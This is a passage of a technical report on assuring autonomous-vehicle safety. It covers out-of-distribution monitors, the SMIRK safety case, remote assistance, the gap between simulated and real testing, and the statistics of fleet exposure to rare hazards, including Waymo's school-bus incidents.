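A monitor is supposed to catch hazards that nobody has listed, but developers have to test it on anomalies that people have selected. Testing it on more examples of the same kinds provides little evidence about new kinds. Suppose it catches all of 300 staged encounters involving only two kinds of object. This supports a miss rate below 1% for those two kinds. For new kinds, the sample size is two, and the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the share of kinds that the monitor misses. To reduce that bound to 10%, the monitor would have to catch all of 29 kinds.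 Even then, the bound holds only if the kinds are a random sample of those the vehicle will meet, and developers can't draw such a sample because they can't select kinds they haven't thought of.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from normal data alone in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. Their standard requires the detector's performance to approach the best that its type of model can achieve as the amount of normal training data grows, whichever of a given set of normal and abnormal distributions it meets.

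They prove that no method meets this standard if the set includes every possible distribution. One reason is that abnormal inputs can look exactly like normal ones. The best decision about such an input depends on how common the abnormal ones are, and normal training data contains no information about that. Detection can be impossible even when the two groups never overlap. In that case, ordinary fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different images, but the number is so large that this helps little in practice.

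Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may vary from problem to problem. Several cases that were impossible under the stricter standard become possible under this one. This is weaker support for an assurance argument, since a developer may not know how much data its own problem needs.

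A monitor that catches 40% of unfamiliar hazards at an acceptable false-alarm rate still makes a vehicle safer. But the theory undermines the claim that a monitor covers whatever testing missed, because this would require a detector that works on every kind of anomaly.

The best available test of an out-of-distribution monitor is probably to freeze a version of it, keep driving, and record whether it flags each new kind of hazard the first time it appears. Nobody chose these hazards to suit the monitor, but the record will still omit any that neither the monitor nor a person detected.

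### SMIRK, a published safety case with a monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete argument of this kind, which is rarely available to examine. SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately simple: a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The safety case covers the machine-learning component and follows AMLAS, a framework from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence.

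SMIRK works in stages:

1. Radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A camera-based detector decides whether the object is a pedestrian.
3. If it is, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If every check passes, the car brakes as hard as it can.

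The monitor therefore has a different purpose from the one in the general argument. An alarm from it stops the car from braking automatically and leaves the human driver in control. Borg and colleagues added the monitor mainly to prevent "ghost braking", meaning emergency braking for something that is not a pedestrian, because a driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

Without the monitor, the detector wrongly reported pedestrians in 0.21% of the verification images within 80 metres, which was above the permitted 0.1%. The monitor reduced this to 0.015%, but at a price:

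| Verification images | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| Missed images of the construction worker, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |
| Missed images of the woman, all distances | 74 | 87 |
| Missed images of the child, all distances | 4,126 | 4,329 |

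The monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed images, nine for each false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 metres, where they matter most. SMIRK still met its requirement because it missed 3.2% of images at that distance, below the limit of 7%.

The added misses were spread unevenly across the three simulated people in the verification data, who were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses, about 92%. The monitor was meant to make the system safer on unfamiliar inputs, but it discarded correct detections of him, probably because it had learned what is normal from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and do not discuss the worker.

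The evidence that the monitor catches unfamiliar objects is also narrow, because the anomalies were only five basic shapes. Cylinders appeared in the development data, cones and spheres in the internal tests, and cubes and pyramids in the verification data. The monitor rejected every one, but two new shapes support only the 78% bound above. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator limits this evidence, because nothing appears in a scene unless somebody puts it there. They also found the autoencoder unreliable at close range and switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

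In whole-system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK also passed 13 scenarios with basic shapes, without any ghost braking, and passed repeats of both sets with small random changes. These tests check the timing of the response, which image scores cannot measure. However, only four of the 25 scenarios included the construction worker, too few to show much about how often the monitor would reject him before the car began to brake. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a single early mistake would prevent braking.

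The argument's structure is sound, and it was published in enough detail for others to find such weaknesses. Its last step depends on an attentive driver, which is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, but a robotaxi has no driver to fall back on.

### Remote assistance as a fallback

Robotaxi companies use remote staff instead. When the software has low confidence, for example about whether a traffic light is red, the vehicle can refer the decision to one of them. Koopman rejects the industry's description of this as optional advice. In his view, robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without remote assistants, except within very tight operating limits. He sets out four conditions for the arrangement to be safe and supports them with examples and engineering judgement rather than measured rates.

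The vehicle has to request help when it needs it. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unusual situations. The results on confidence-based detectors support his view, at least for photographs. So does the Cruise crash, in which the robotaxi misjudged the collision and started to pull over without waiting for permission.

The assistant also has to understand the situation, which may require more than a live view. They may need to know whether a person on the ground fell or was hit, whether the vehicle passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under the tyres. In the Cruise crash, an assistant with the right camera view might have kept the vehicle still.

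Koopman estimates that a remote assistant could need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex situation. A vehicle travelling at 25 mph covers more than 200 metres in 20 seconds, so remote assistance can't prevent an imminent collision. It can only help after the vehicle has recognised a problem and slowed down or stopped by itself, and stopping is not always safe. The assistant also needs enough control to resolve the problem, and some companies may not allow remote staff to move a vehicle.

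Finally, assistants make mistakes that the vehicle can't correct. Software that can't tell whether a light is red has no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman calls for training, qualification and monitoring. This is the easiest of the four conditions to measure, because a company can mix recorded requests with known answers into its assistants' normal work and count the errors.

Koopman claims that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. That is too broad to be useful in an investigation. When the pedestrian entered the Cruise robotaxi's lane, for example, it was too late for a request for help to make a difference. Counting that crash as a failure to ask in time would hide the slow braking command and the weak prediction.

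A company also needs enough assistants for its busiest moments. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each average 12 mph and ask for help once every 500 miles. Together they make 24 requests an hour, and if each takes a minute, one assistant can handle them. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and half the fleet asks for help at once, the requests add up to 500 minutes of work. Five assistants would need 100 minutes to clear them, while vehicles sit stopped in the road.

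## Using synthetic and simulated corner cases as evidence

Developers rarely see in ordinary driving the unfamiliar objects they need to test a monitor or the perception software behind it, but they can make their own corner cases with computer graphics and generative models. This costs little, endangers nobody and lets engineers rerun the same encounter after every software change. What the results show about real roads depends on how closely the artificial encounter resembles a real one, and on the claim the developer wants to support.

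### Four ways to make a corner case

The least artificial method inserts an object into real sensor data. In a camera image, software draws the object and blends it in. In lidar data, it keeps the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each point, so that the object hides whatever is behind it. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this live as a small vehicle drove, and call it mixed reality. The surroundings, light and sensor noise stay real, but the object, which is usually the most important part of a corner-case test, is artificial.

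A game-engine simulator such as CARLA builds the whole scene from three-dimensional models. Engineers control every detail, and the simulation is closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next. *DriveE2E* (2025) recreates 15 real intersections in CARLA, with 800 traffic scenarios selected from more than 100 hours of roadside recordings. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does, so a simulated cyclist will ride into a car that pulls out slowly, even where a real cyclist might swerve to avoid it.

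In neural rendering, a network learns a three-dimensional scene from images recorded on a drive, then produces what the cameras would have seen from another position. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) uses this method for photorealistic closed-loop safety tests. The images are good near the recorded path, but *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) reports that their quality falls quickly as the vehicle moves away from it. Emergency swerving takes the vehicle off that path, so a test of it depends on the method's lowest-quality images.

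Generative world models learn from video to predict the next images, given the vehicle's actions. They can produce scenes that nobody recorded or built. *ReSim* (2025), for example, learned from a large collection of human driving videos. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robot arms, warns that such models still invent things and reproduce real physics poorly. In a driving test, such a model might show a pedestrian who vanishes behind a van and never reappears.

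### What developers report about their own tools

Companies' accounts explain what these tools are for but say little about how accurate they are.

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a blog post from a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, describes two tools, Meteor and Genario. Meteor searches the company's driving recordings for failures that are likely to recur, and proposes a cause. In the post's example, the proposed cause is that the perception model gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road. Meteor then looks for other recordings that would confirm or refute this explanation. Genario creates photorealistic versions of the confirmed failure, with different object shapes, lighting and weather, mainly for training.

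Checking an explanation against real recordings before generating anything is good practice. Mobileye says Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that will hardly ever recur. That is sensible for training, but the tools therefore do little about the thousands of individually rare hazards in a heavy-tailed system. Mobileye's post doesn't include failure rates from before and after the training.

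NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior*, a promotional page updated in May 2026, recommends the company's own open-source simulator, AlpaSim. The simulator uses neural rendering, and NVIDIA offers roughly 900 reconstructed scenes and advertises "millions of virtual miles". One million miles spread over 900 scenes would be more than 1,100 miles in each, so most of that distance would repeat the same places and provide far less evidence than a million miles of fresh driving. The page includes no measurements of how closely the simulator matches real driving.

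In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) mention Waymo's SurfelGAN technique, which generates realistic simulated sensor data without anyone building the virtual scene by hand.

### What a simulated failure, pass or rate can support

Synthetic data can improve a model without being a valid test of it. *NeuralSRender* (2026) used a video generator to make CARLA scenes look more realistic, then trained object detectors on the results. On real photographs, average precision at the 50% overlap threshold rose from 35.1 with the original CARLA images to 40.6. Another version of the generator, guided only by the distance of each point, lowered the score to 30.9, so more processing does not always produce more useful images. These scores on real photographs are evidence about the value of the synthetic images for training, but the experiment did not test whether a detector's score on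 the synthetic images predicts its score on real ones.

Engineers need to investigate a simulated failure because either the vehicle's software or the simulator may have caused it. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call a simulated failure that does not occur in reality a false alarm. If engineers reproduce the failure even once on a closed course or on real recordings, they have shown that the software can fail in this way, regardless of the simulator's accuracy.

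A simulated pass is harder to use as evidence, because it shows that the vehicle would also pass on the road only if the simulator is accurate for this software in this kind of encounter. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) gives an example from driving tests with a small ground vehicle. Control models that succeeded in fewer than 60% of simulated runs consistently failed in reality, but a high simulated success rate did not guarantee real success. The simulator was useful for rejecting poor models and ranking the rest, but its results were not enough to approve one.

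A failure rate also requires real-world frequencies, because testers deliberately simulate dangerous encounters more often than vehicles meet them. Suppose a developer simulates equal numbers of ordinary pedestrian crossings and of people stepping out from behind a van:

| Encounter | Real share | Simulated | Failures | Failure rate | Real share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crossing | 99.9% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.010% |
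| From behind a van | 0.1% | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 0.008% |
| Total | 100% | 20,000 | 801 | 4.0% | 0.018% |

The vehicle failed in 4% of the simulations, but its estimated failure rate on the road is 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 encounters. If people actually step out from behind vans in 1% of encounters, that rate rises to 1 in 1,100. An error in the estimated frequency of an event can matter as much as a flaw in the simulator.

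Statisticians call this correction importance sampling. The weight for each test is the scenario's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test programme, written *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022). *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by the assurance company DNV, describes how to choose the scenarios. A statistical model learns from early results where safe conditions become unsafe, and testers concentrate later runs there.

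DNV recommends drawing some of the tests from ordinary conditions, in case the model has missed a dangerous region. Scenarios in such a region would otherwise almost never appear in testing, and any that did would have very large weights. If half the tests come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 2. The method can then give an upper bound on the failure rate, but DNV notes that the bound holds only if the simulator and the assumed frequencies are accurate enough.

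### How to measure the sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour on simulated inputs and on the real inputs they represent. To measure it, engineers need matched pairs:

1. Take a set of real encounters and rebuild each one in the simulator, with the same road, positions, speeds and light.
2. Run the same software version on both members of each pair, several times if the results vary between runs.
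3. Compare the overall scores.
4. Count the pairs in which only the real run failed, only the simulated run failed, or both failed.

Two sets of tests can have the same score even when the system fails in different encounters. If a system fails in 10 of 200 real encounters and in 10 of their simulated copies, both scores are 95%. If only two of those failures occur in the same encounters, the simulation has failed to reproduce eight of the ten real failures.

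Researchers can also pair individual objects. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) matches real objects with synthetic ones and compares how well a detector handles the two in each pair. The paper demonstrates this on rocks in lunar scenes, but the same comparison would work for pedestrians.

### Comparing a small car with its digital twin

Stocco and colleagues compared a physical car with its digital twin, a detailed virtual copy. The car was a 1:16-scale model that drove at no more than 3.1 mph on an 11-metre indoor track with no traffic. Three neural networks steered it from camera images. The researchers applied 19 kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels each. They ran one physical and one simulated lap for each combination of network, damage and level, which gave 285 pairs of laps. They scored each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (leaving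 the track permanently in the first sector).

| Network | Same severity | Worse in reality | Worse in simulation | Average severity, simulated | Average severity, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Chauffeur | 48 | 29 | 18 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Epoch | 68 | 11 | 16 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| All pairs | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) | – | – |

Epoch's results show why engineers need to compare individual tests. Its average severity was almost the same in simulation and in the physical world, yet the results differed in 27 of its 95 pairs of tests. The simulator's passes were also unreliable. The physical car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 damaged-image tests in which the simulated car completed the lap without a failure.

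For deliberate attacks on the images, the difference was reversed. Of 36 pairs with patterns designed to steer the car off course, 20 had the same result in simulation and reality, and 16 had a worse result in simulation. A simulator can therefore make one kind of test too easy and another too hard, so developers cannot correct all its results with a single factor.

In undamaged conditions, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and in the physical world were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical car's position in the lane differed and its path was less smooth. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have missed these differences. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images, mechanical parts and the delay between a command and the car's response may explain them.

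To choose which simulated passes to check physically, Stocco and colleagues selected those in which the network's steering predictions were most uncertain. This cut the physical runs from 86 to 42 and caught 21 of the 25 real failures. They describe the four missed cases as 5% of the tests, but all four were severe failures, in which the car left the track and could not return. The method therefore missed 19% of the 21 severe failures.

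Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the virtual and physical cars, each on 30 laps in its own environment, so some of the differences in these figures may come from the networks rather than the simulator. Each test was only one lap, so other differences may be due to chance. The study is strong evidence that a digital twin that looks faithful can mislead testers, but 29% is not an estimate for full-size vehicles on real streets.

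Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco then tested which part of a simulator makes its results differ from real driving. They used another small vehicle, with a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor, and ran both an end-to-end network and a system with separate perception and planning. They compared four set-ups on matched indoor tracks with obstacles: full simulation, a real vehicle receiving simulated sensor data, mixed reality, and a fully real test. Errors in simulated sensing affected the driving more than errors in simulated steering and speed. Mixed reality best reproduced the failures seen in the real test.

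Mixed reality has an advantage in such a comparison because most of its sensor data is real. The remaining errors come from the inserted objects, which in those tests were simple obstacles that the researchers could also place on the real track. The result is weaker evidence about a virtual wheelchair user, whose shape and movement are harder to imitate.

Few studies trace the gap between simulation and reality from the sensors through to the safety outcome. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study may therefore show that simulated images are realistic without testing whether the vehicle would brake in the same situations as on the road.

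### Gaps in reconstructed drives

Reconstruction makes matched pairs easy to obtain, because engineers can rerun the original drive and compare the rendered images with the recorded ones. *NeuroNCAP* did this on 14 recorded sequences with two driving systems, UniAD and VAD. UniAD detected objects almost equally well in both versions, while VAD's results differed by about three points on nuScenes' overall detection score. The rendered images thus substituted adequately for the recorded ones with UniAD but less well with VAD, so a developer cannot rely on a fidelity test that used someone else's software.

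Engineers can shrink the gap by changing the software instead of the simulator. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* found that training perception models further on rendered images substantially reduced the gap, with little or no loss of accuracy on real images. The smaller gap applies only to the retrained models, so it is irrelevant to a vehicle running the earlier version.

A synthetic image can look realistic and still be a poor substitute for a real one, because a neural network can react to differences that people don't notice. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) explains the saying "photo-realistic is not real" this way. A synthetic image that differs slightly from its real counterpart is sure to produce a similar output only if the network tolerates differences of that size, and developers often don't know whether it does.

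A system can also produce the same output for a real scene and its simulated copy for different reasons. A network might brake for a real pedestrian because of the person's legs and for the simulated copy because of an unnaturally sharp shadow. It would pass both tests, but the simulated one would be little evidence of how it responds to a pedestrian whose legs aren't visible. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) compares the image features that decide a system's output in each version of a scene. On 2,126 matched pairs of real and synthetic driving images, this method found differences that comparing outputs missed.

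### The missing real examples

All these measurements used scenes that exist both in real recordings and in simulation, but such scenes are hard to get for rare hazards. Engineers need real recordings of wheelchair users to check that a simulated one is realistic, but they simulated one because they lacked those recordings. *NeuroNCAP*'s comparison used the original drives, not the versions altered to create a collision risk, because only the originals have real counterparts with known correct answers.

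A generator trained on the same driving data as a detector can have the same gaps. If the recordings contain no wheelchair users, the generator may draw them badly, or make them look like the seated people elsewhere in its training data. The detector may then recognise the generated images because it learned from the same recordings. A model trained on general internet video will probably have had examples of wheelchairs to learn from, but not data on how they reflect lidar or how quickly they cross a particular kind of kerb.

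*ReSim*, a model that generates driving videos, was apparently trained on some simulated driving as well as videos of human drivers, because human drivers rarely drive dangerously. When its developers asked people to compare its videos of dangerous driving with those of other models, *ReSim* received the most votes for realism. This is evidence that people find the videos convincing, but perception software may not respond to them as it would to a real scene.

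Engineers can partly escape this circularity, for example by checking one element of the simulated scene against real images. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) reports that no real dataset matched the exact arrangements in which its synthetic tests had found errors. The researchers therefore cut real cars out of photographs and placed one in front of another to hide different amounts of the car behind. The effect on the tested models followed nearly the same order as in the synthetic images, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the synthetic results on partly hidden cars, but the check did not cover materials, weather or other kinds of object.

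When engineers lack a real example of a hazard, they can stage one. For instance, they can film a dummy in a wheelchair on a closed course, recreate the scene in the simulator, and compare the two. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash did not include this comparison because it assumed perfect sensors.

The strongest check of a simulator uses real rare encounters that its builders have never seen. Testers rebuild each one in simulation, predict whether the software will fail, and only then look at the real outcome. If the predictions are right for 20 different kinds of hazard, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of kinds that the simulator gets wrong. The bound holds only if those 20 are a fair sample of such hazards.

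### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

Where simulated and real results agree reasonably well, statistical methods can use cheap simulations to improve an estimate from expensive real tests. In a control-variates method, testers simulate the same scenarios they tested in reality, compare the average result with the simulator's average over many more scenarios, and use the difference to adjust the real average.

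Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average closest distance between its vehicle and a pedestrian. It has 100 real encounters, simulated copies of those 100, and 900 more encounters that exist only in simulation.

| Measurement | Average closest distance |
|---|---|
| 100 real encounters | 2.10 m |
| Simulated copies of those 100 | 2.40 m |
| 900 other simulated encounters | 2.30 m |

The simulated copies average 0.10 m more than the other simulated encounters, so the 100 real encounters were probably a little easier than usual. The estimate is:

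real average − *β* × (average of simulated copies − average of other simulations)

With *β* = 1 this gives 2.10 − 0.10 = 2.00 m. Basic prediction-powered inference does the same calculation in a different order. It adds the average difference between real and simulated results in the pairs, −0.30 m, to the simulator's average of 2.30 m. If the simulated distances are all too long by the same amount, the error cancels and the estimate is unaffected.

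Control variates choose *β* to suit the data. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulations and a correlation of *ρ* between real and simulated results, the best choice reduces the variance of the estimate to this fraction of its value from real tests alone:

1 − (*k*/(*n* + *k*)) × *ρ*²

For the 100 pairs and 900 extra simulations, assuming that real and simulated distances vary by the same amount, the results are:

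| Correlation | Change in variance with *β* = 1 | Change with the best *β* | Real tests the best estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | +97% | −0.4% | 100 |
| 0.5 | +11% | −23% | 129 |
| 0.7 | −29% | −44% | 179 |
| 0.9 | −69% | −73% | 369 |

When the correlation is below about 0.56, the basic correction makes this estimate worse than one from the real tests alone. Running more simulations hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number cannot reduce the variance by more than 25%.

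Published results follow the same pattern. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired 138 real drives through intersections with neural reconstructions and added 781 simulated drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real drives alone would have needed 807 drives to match that precision. The very high correlation is probably partly due to each reconstruction using the same road and traffic as the real drive. The same method gained almost nothing for a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07.

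Badithela and colleagues found the same with a robot arm. With 60 paired trials, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% when the correlation was 0.72, by about 20% when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was −0.05. They also warn that the control-variates method in *Sim2Val* can produce confidence intervals that are too narrow, because it estimates the variance from a small sample. In their tests, its intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations. They recommend intervals that are valid for any sample size, which are wider but maintain their stated confidence level.

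Exact pairs aren't always available, for instance when a developer has only results from an older software version or another country. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a model on such data to predict the result of each encounter, then use real results to correct its errors. Using earlier tests in the United States to help estimate a planner's error in Germany reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. Using results from five earlier versions of a planner reduced variance by 38.4%, although the "real" performance in that experiment was itself simulated.

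The old data may come from anywhere, but the encounters in the final calculation must be a fair sample of those the vehicle will meet. Data that engineers collected because it was interesting does not qualify unless they weight it to correct for that selection.

### Why this helps little with very rare failures

*Sim2Val* and *X4Val* both estimate averages, and their developers leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work. The difficulty is basic. A real failure occurs either where the simulation also fails or where it passes, so:

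real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of encounters that pass in simulation but fail in reality

Simulation can estimate the simulated failure rate as precisely as the developer likes, but only real tests can measure how often simulation and reality disagree. If 1,000 encounters run both in reality and in simulation show no mismatch, the 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate is 0.3%. Without any simulation, 1,000 failure-free real encounters would give the same bound on the real failure rate. A million more simulated passes would not lower the mismatch bound.

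Methods that combine real and simulated tests help more when failures are common enough to appear in a small real sample. Suppose a vehicle fails to stop in 10 of 40 staged crossings with a dummy in a wheelchair, and results from simulated copies of those crossings have a correlation of 0.7 with the real results. Adding 400 further simulations would make the estimated failure rate about as precise as 72 real tests alone would. The estimate would apply only to the staged crossings.

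## Calculating how often a fleet meets a rare hazard

Simulation cannot replace real encounters with rare hazards. A robotaxi fleet in daily service has these encounters far more often than a test programme does, and it regularly meets hazards that most human drivers never see.

### Miles multiplied by rate

The calculation is short:

expected encounters = miles driven × encounters per mile

If a hazard occurs at a steady rate and the encounters are independent, the number of encounters follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is *λ*, the probability of exactly *k* encounters is e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!, so the probability of none is e^(−*λ*). The standard deviation is √*λ*.

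The mileage should come from the operator's own records, because press figures can be out of date. Waymo's safety page gives 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. An earlier copy of the page gave 220.6 million up to the end of March, so the fleet drove 50.7 million miles from April through June, or about 3.9 million a week. That is close to the "over 4 million miles weekly" that Waymo cites elsewhere. Infobae's report on the June data gives about two million miles a week, the figure NHTSA used in late 2025. Using it would roughly halve every quarterly number below.

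| Hazard met once every | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of none | Expected in a quarter | Chance of none in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 271 | Almost 0 | 51 | Almost 0 |
| 10 million miles | 27 | Almost 0 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | 7% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 billion miles | 0.27 | 76% | 0.05 | 95% |

A person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, the average Infobae cites, has about an 8% chance of meeting the hazard in the second row. The fleet meets it about five times a quarter. Under a Poisson model, the total would lie between about 17 and 38 in 95% of cases, and a single quarter could have anywhere from one to ten encounters. A rise from two encounters in one quarter to eight in the next is therefore weak evidence that the hazard has become more common.

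The rate also differs from place to place. Waymo's total covers five metropolitan areas, so it appears to leave out newer markets such as Miami. Atlanta contributes only 8.6 million miles. If a hazard occurred only there, once every 10 million miles on average, there would be a 42% chance that the fleet had never met it. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snowfall, so the mileage provides almost no evidence about snow.

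Crash counts can rise with mileage even when the vehicles improve. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while the crash rate per million miles fell. If the fleet drove five times as many miles per month with the same software, it would meet a once-in-100-million-mile hazard about every five weeks instead of every six months.

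Some events that seem unrepeatable recur at this scale. According to Infobae, a human driver in Dallas hit a pedestrian in 2026, and the impact threw the pedestrian against a Waymo vehicle. The pedestrian died. The Cruise crash in San Francisco began similarly.

### The pedestrian detector in a large fleet

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical pedestrian detector installs it in a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter and passes five pedestrians per mile. The fleet would have 250 million pedestrian encounters a quarter. The 30,000 encounters in the test set correspond to 6,000 miles, which the fleet would cover in about 16 minutes.

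| Group | Share of pedestrians | Encounters a quarter | Upper bound on miss rate from the test | Misses a quarter at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | All | 250 million | 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 |
| People pushing bicycles | 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 63% | About 16,000 |
| Wheelchair users | 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 | None (100%) | 2,500 |

The detector missed nothing in the test, but that result does not rule out 25,000 misses a quarter. The true number may be far lower, and most misses would do no harm.

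The fleet could also fill the gap in the test data quickly. It would meet 299 wheelchair users in about 11 days, enough to lower the bound for that group to 1% if the detector missed none of them. Counting them is difficult because, if the detector overlooks a wheelchair user and nothing goes wrong, the vehicle's log may contain no entry for that person. The developer needs a check that does not depend on the detector, such as people reviewing a random sample of recordings. For stopped school buses, cameras on the buses provided such a check.

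### Why encounters and failures cluster

The Poisson formula assumes independent encounters, but vehicles in one fleet share software and often streets and weather. When a planned road closure begins, every vehicle on that route encounters it. A storm or power cut can affect vehicles across a whole city within minutes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) mentions Waymo vehicles that shut down during a San Francisco power cut and others that disrupted traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

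If a hazard still reaches vehicles once per 10 million miles on average, but each event reaches five vehicles, the expected number of encounters in 271 million miles is still 27, but they come from only about 5.4 events. The standard deviation rises from 5 to 12 encounters. The chance of a quarter with no encounters rises from 0.6% to 36%, so such a quarter is much weaker evidence that the hazard has gone away.

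Shared software also makes the failures cluster. If one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next may well read them correctly, but five vehicles with the same software will probably all make the same mistake and keep making it until somebody changes the software or takes them off the road.

### School buses and a fault that arrived with an update

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The agency concluded that other such incidents were likely, partly because the fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding two million a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, eventually documented 19 such incidents. In one, a student who had just crossed in front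 of the vehicle was still in the road.

Before the investigation ended, Waymo traced the fault to an interaction between two parts of its software. The vehicles already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a vehicle stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the vehicle drove on to clear the road. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault.

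School buses are common, so the problem was not a gap in rare data. A detection score would not have exposed it either, because the vehicles were already slowing or stopping for the bus. Rerunning old school-bus encounters through the complete system before the release might have exposed it. Yet Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called one of the passes an "edge case".

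Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025) quotes the Austin school district's police chief on a case on 1 December, when a Waymo vehicle passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo replied that the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses.

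Another pass, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo vehicle in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students. It asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The preliminary findings support Waymo's point that people often break this law, but they also show that fixing the software's reasoning does not prevent every such pass.

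In November 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. That alone does not prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks, while the query opened almost a year after the remedy, when the fleet's weekly mileage had roughly doubled. Equal numbers of incidents before and after the fix would mean a much lower rate per mile afterwards. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, the later ones happened within about 15 weeks of the fix, and the drop in incidents per mile over that period was much smaller.

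### Flooded roads

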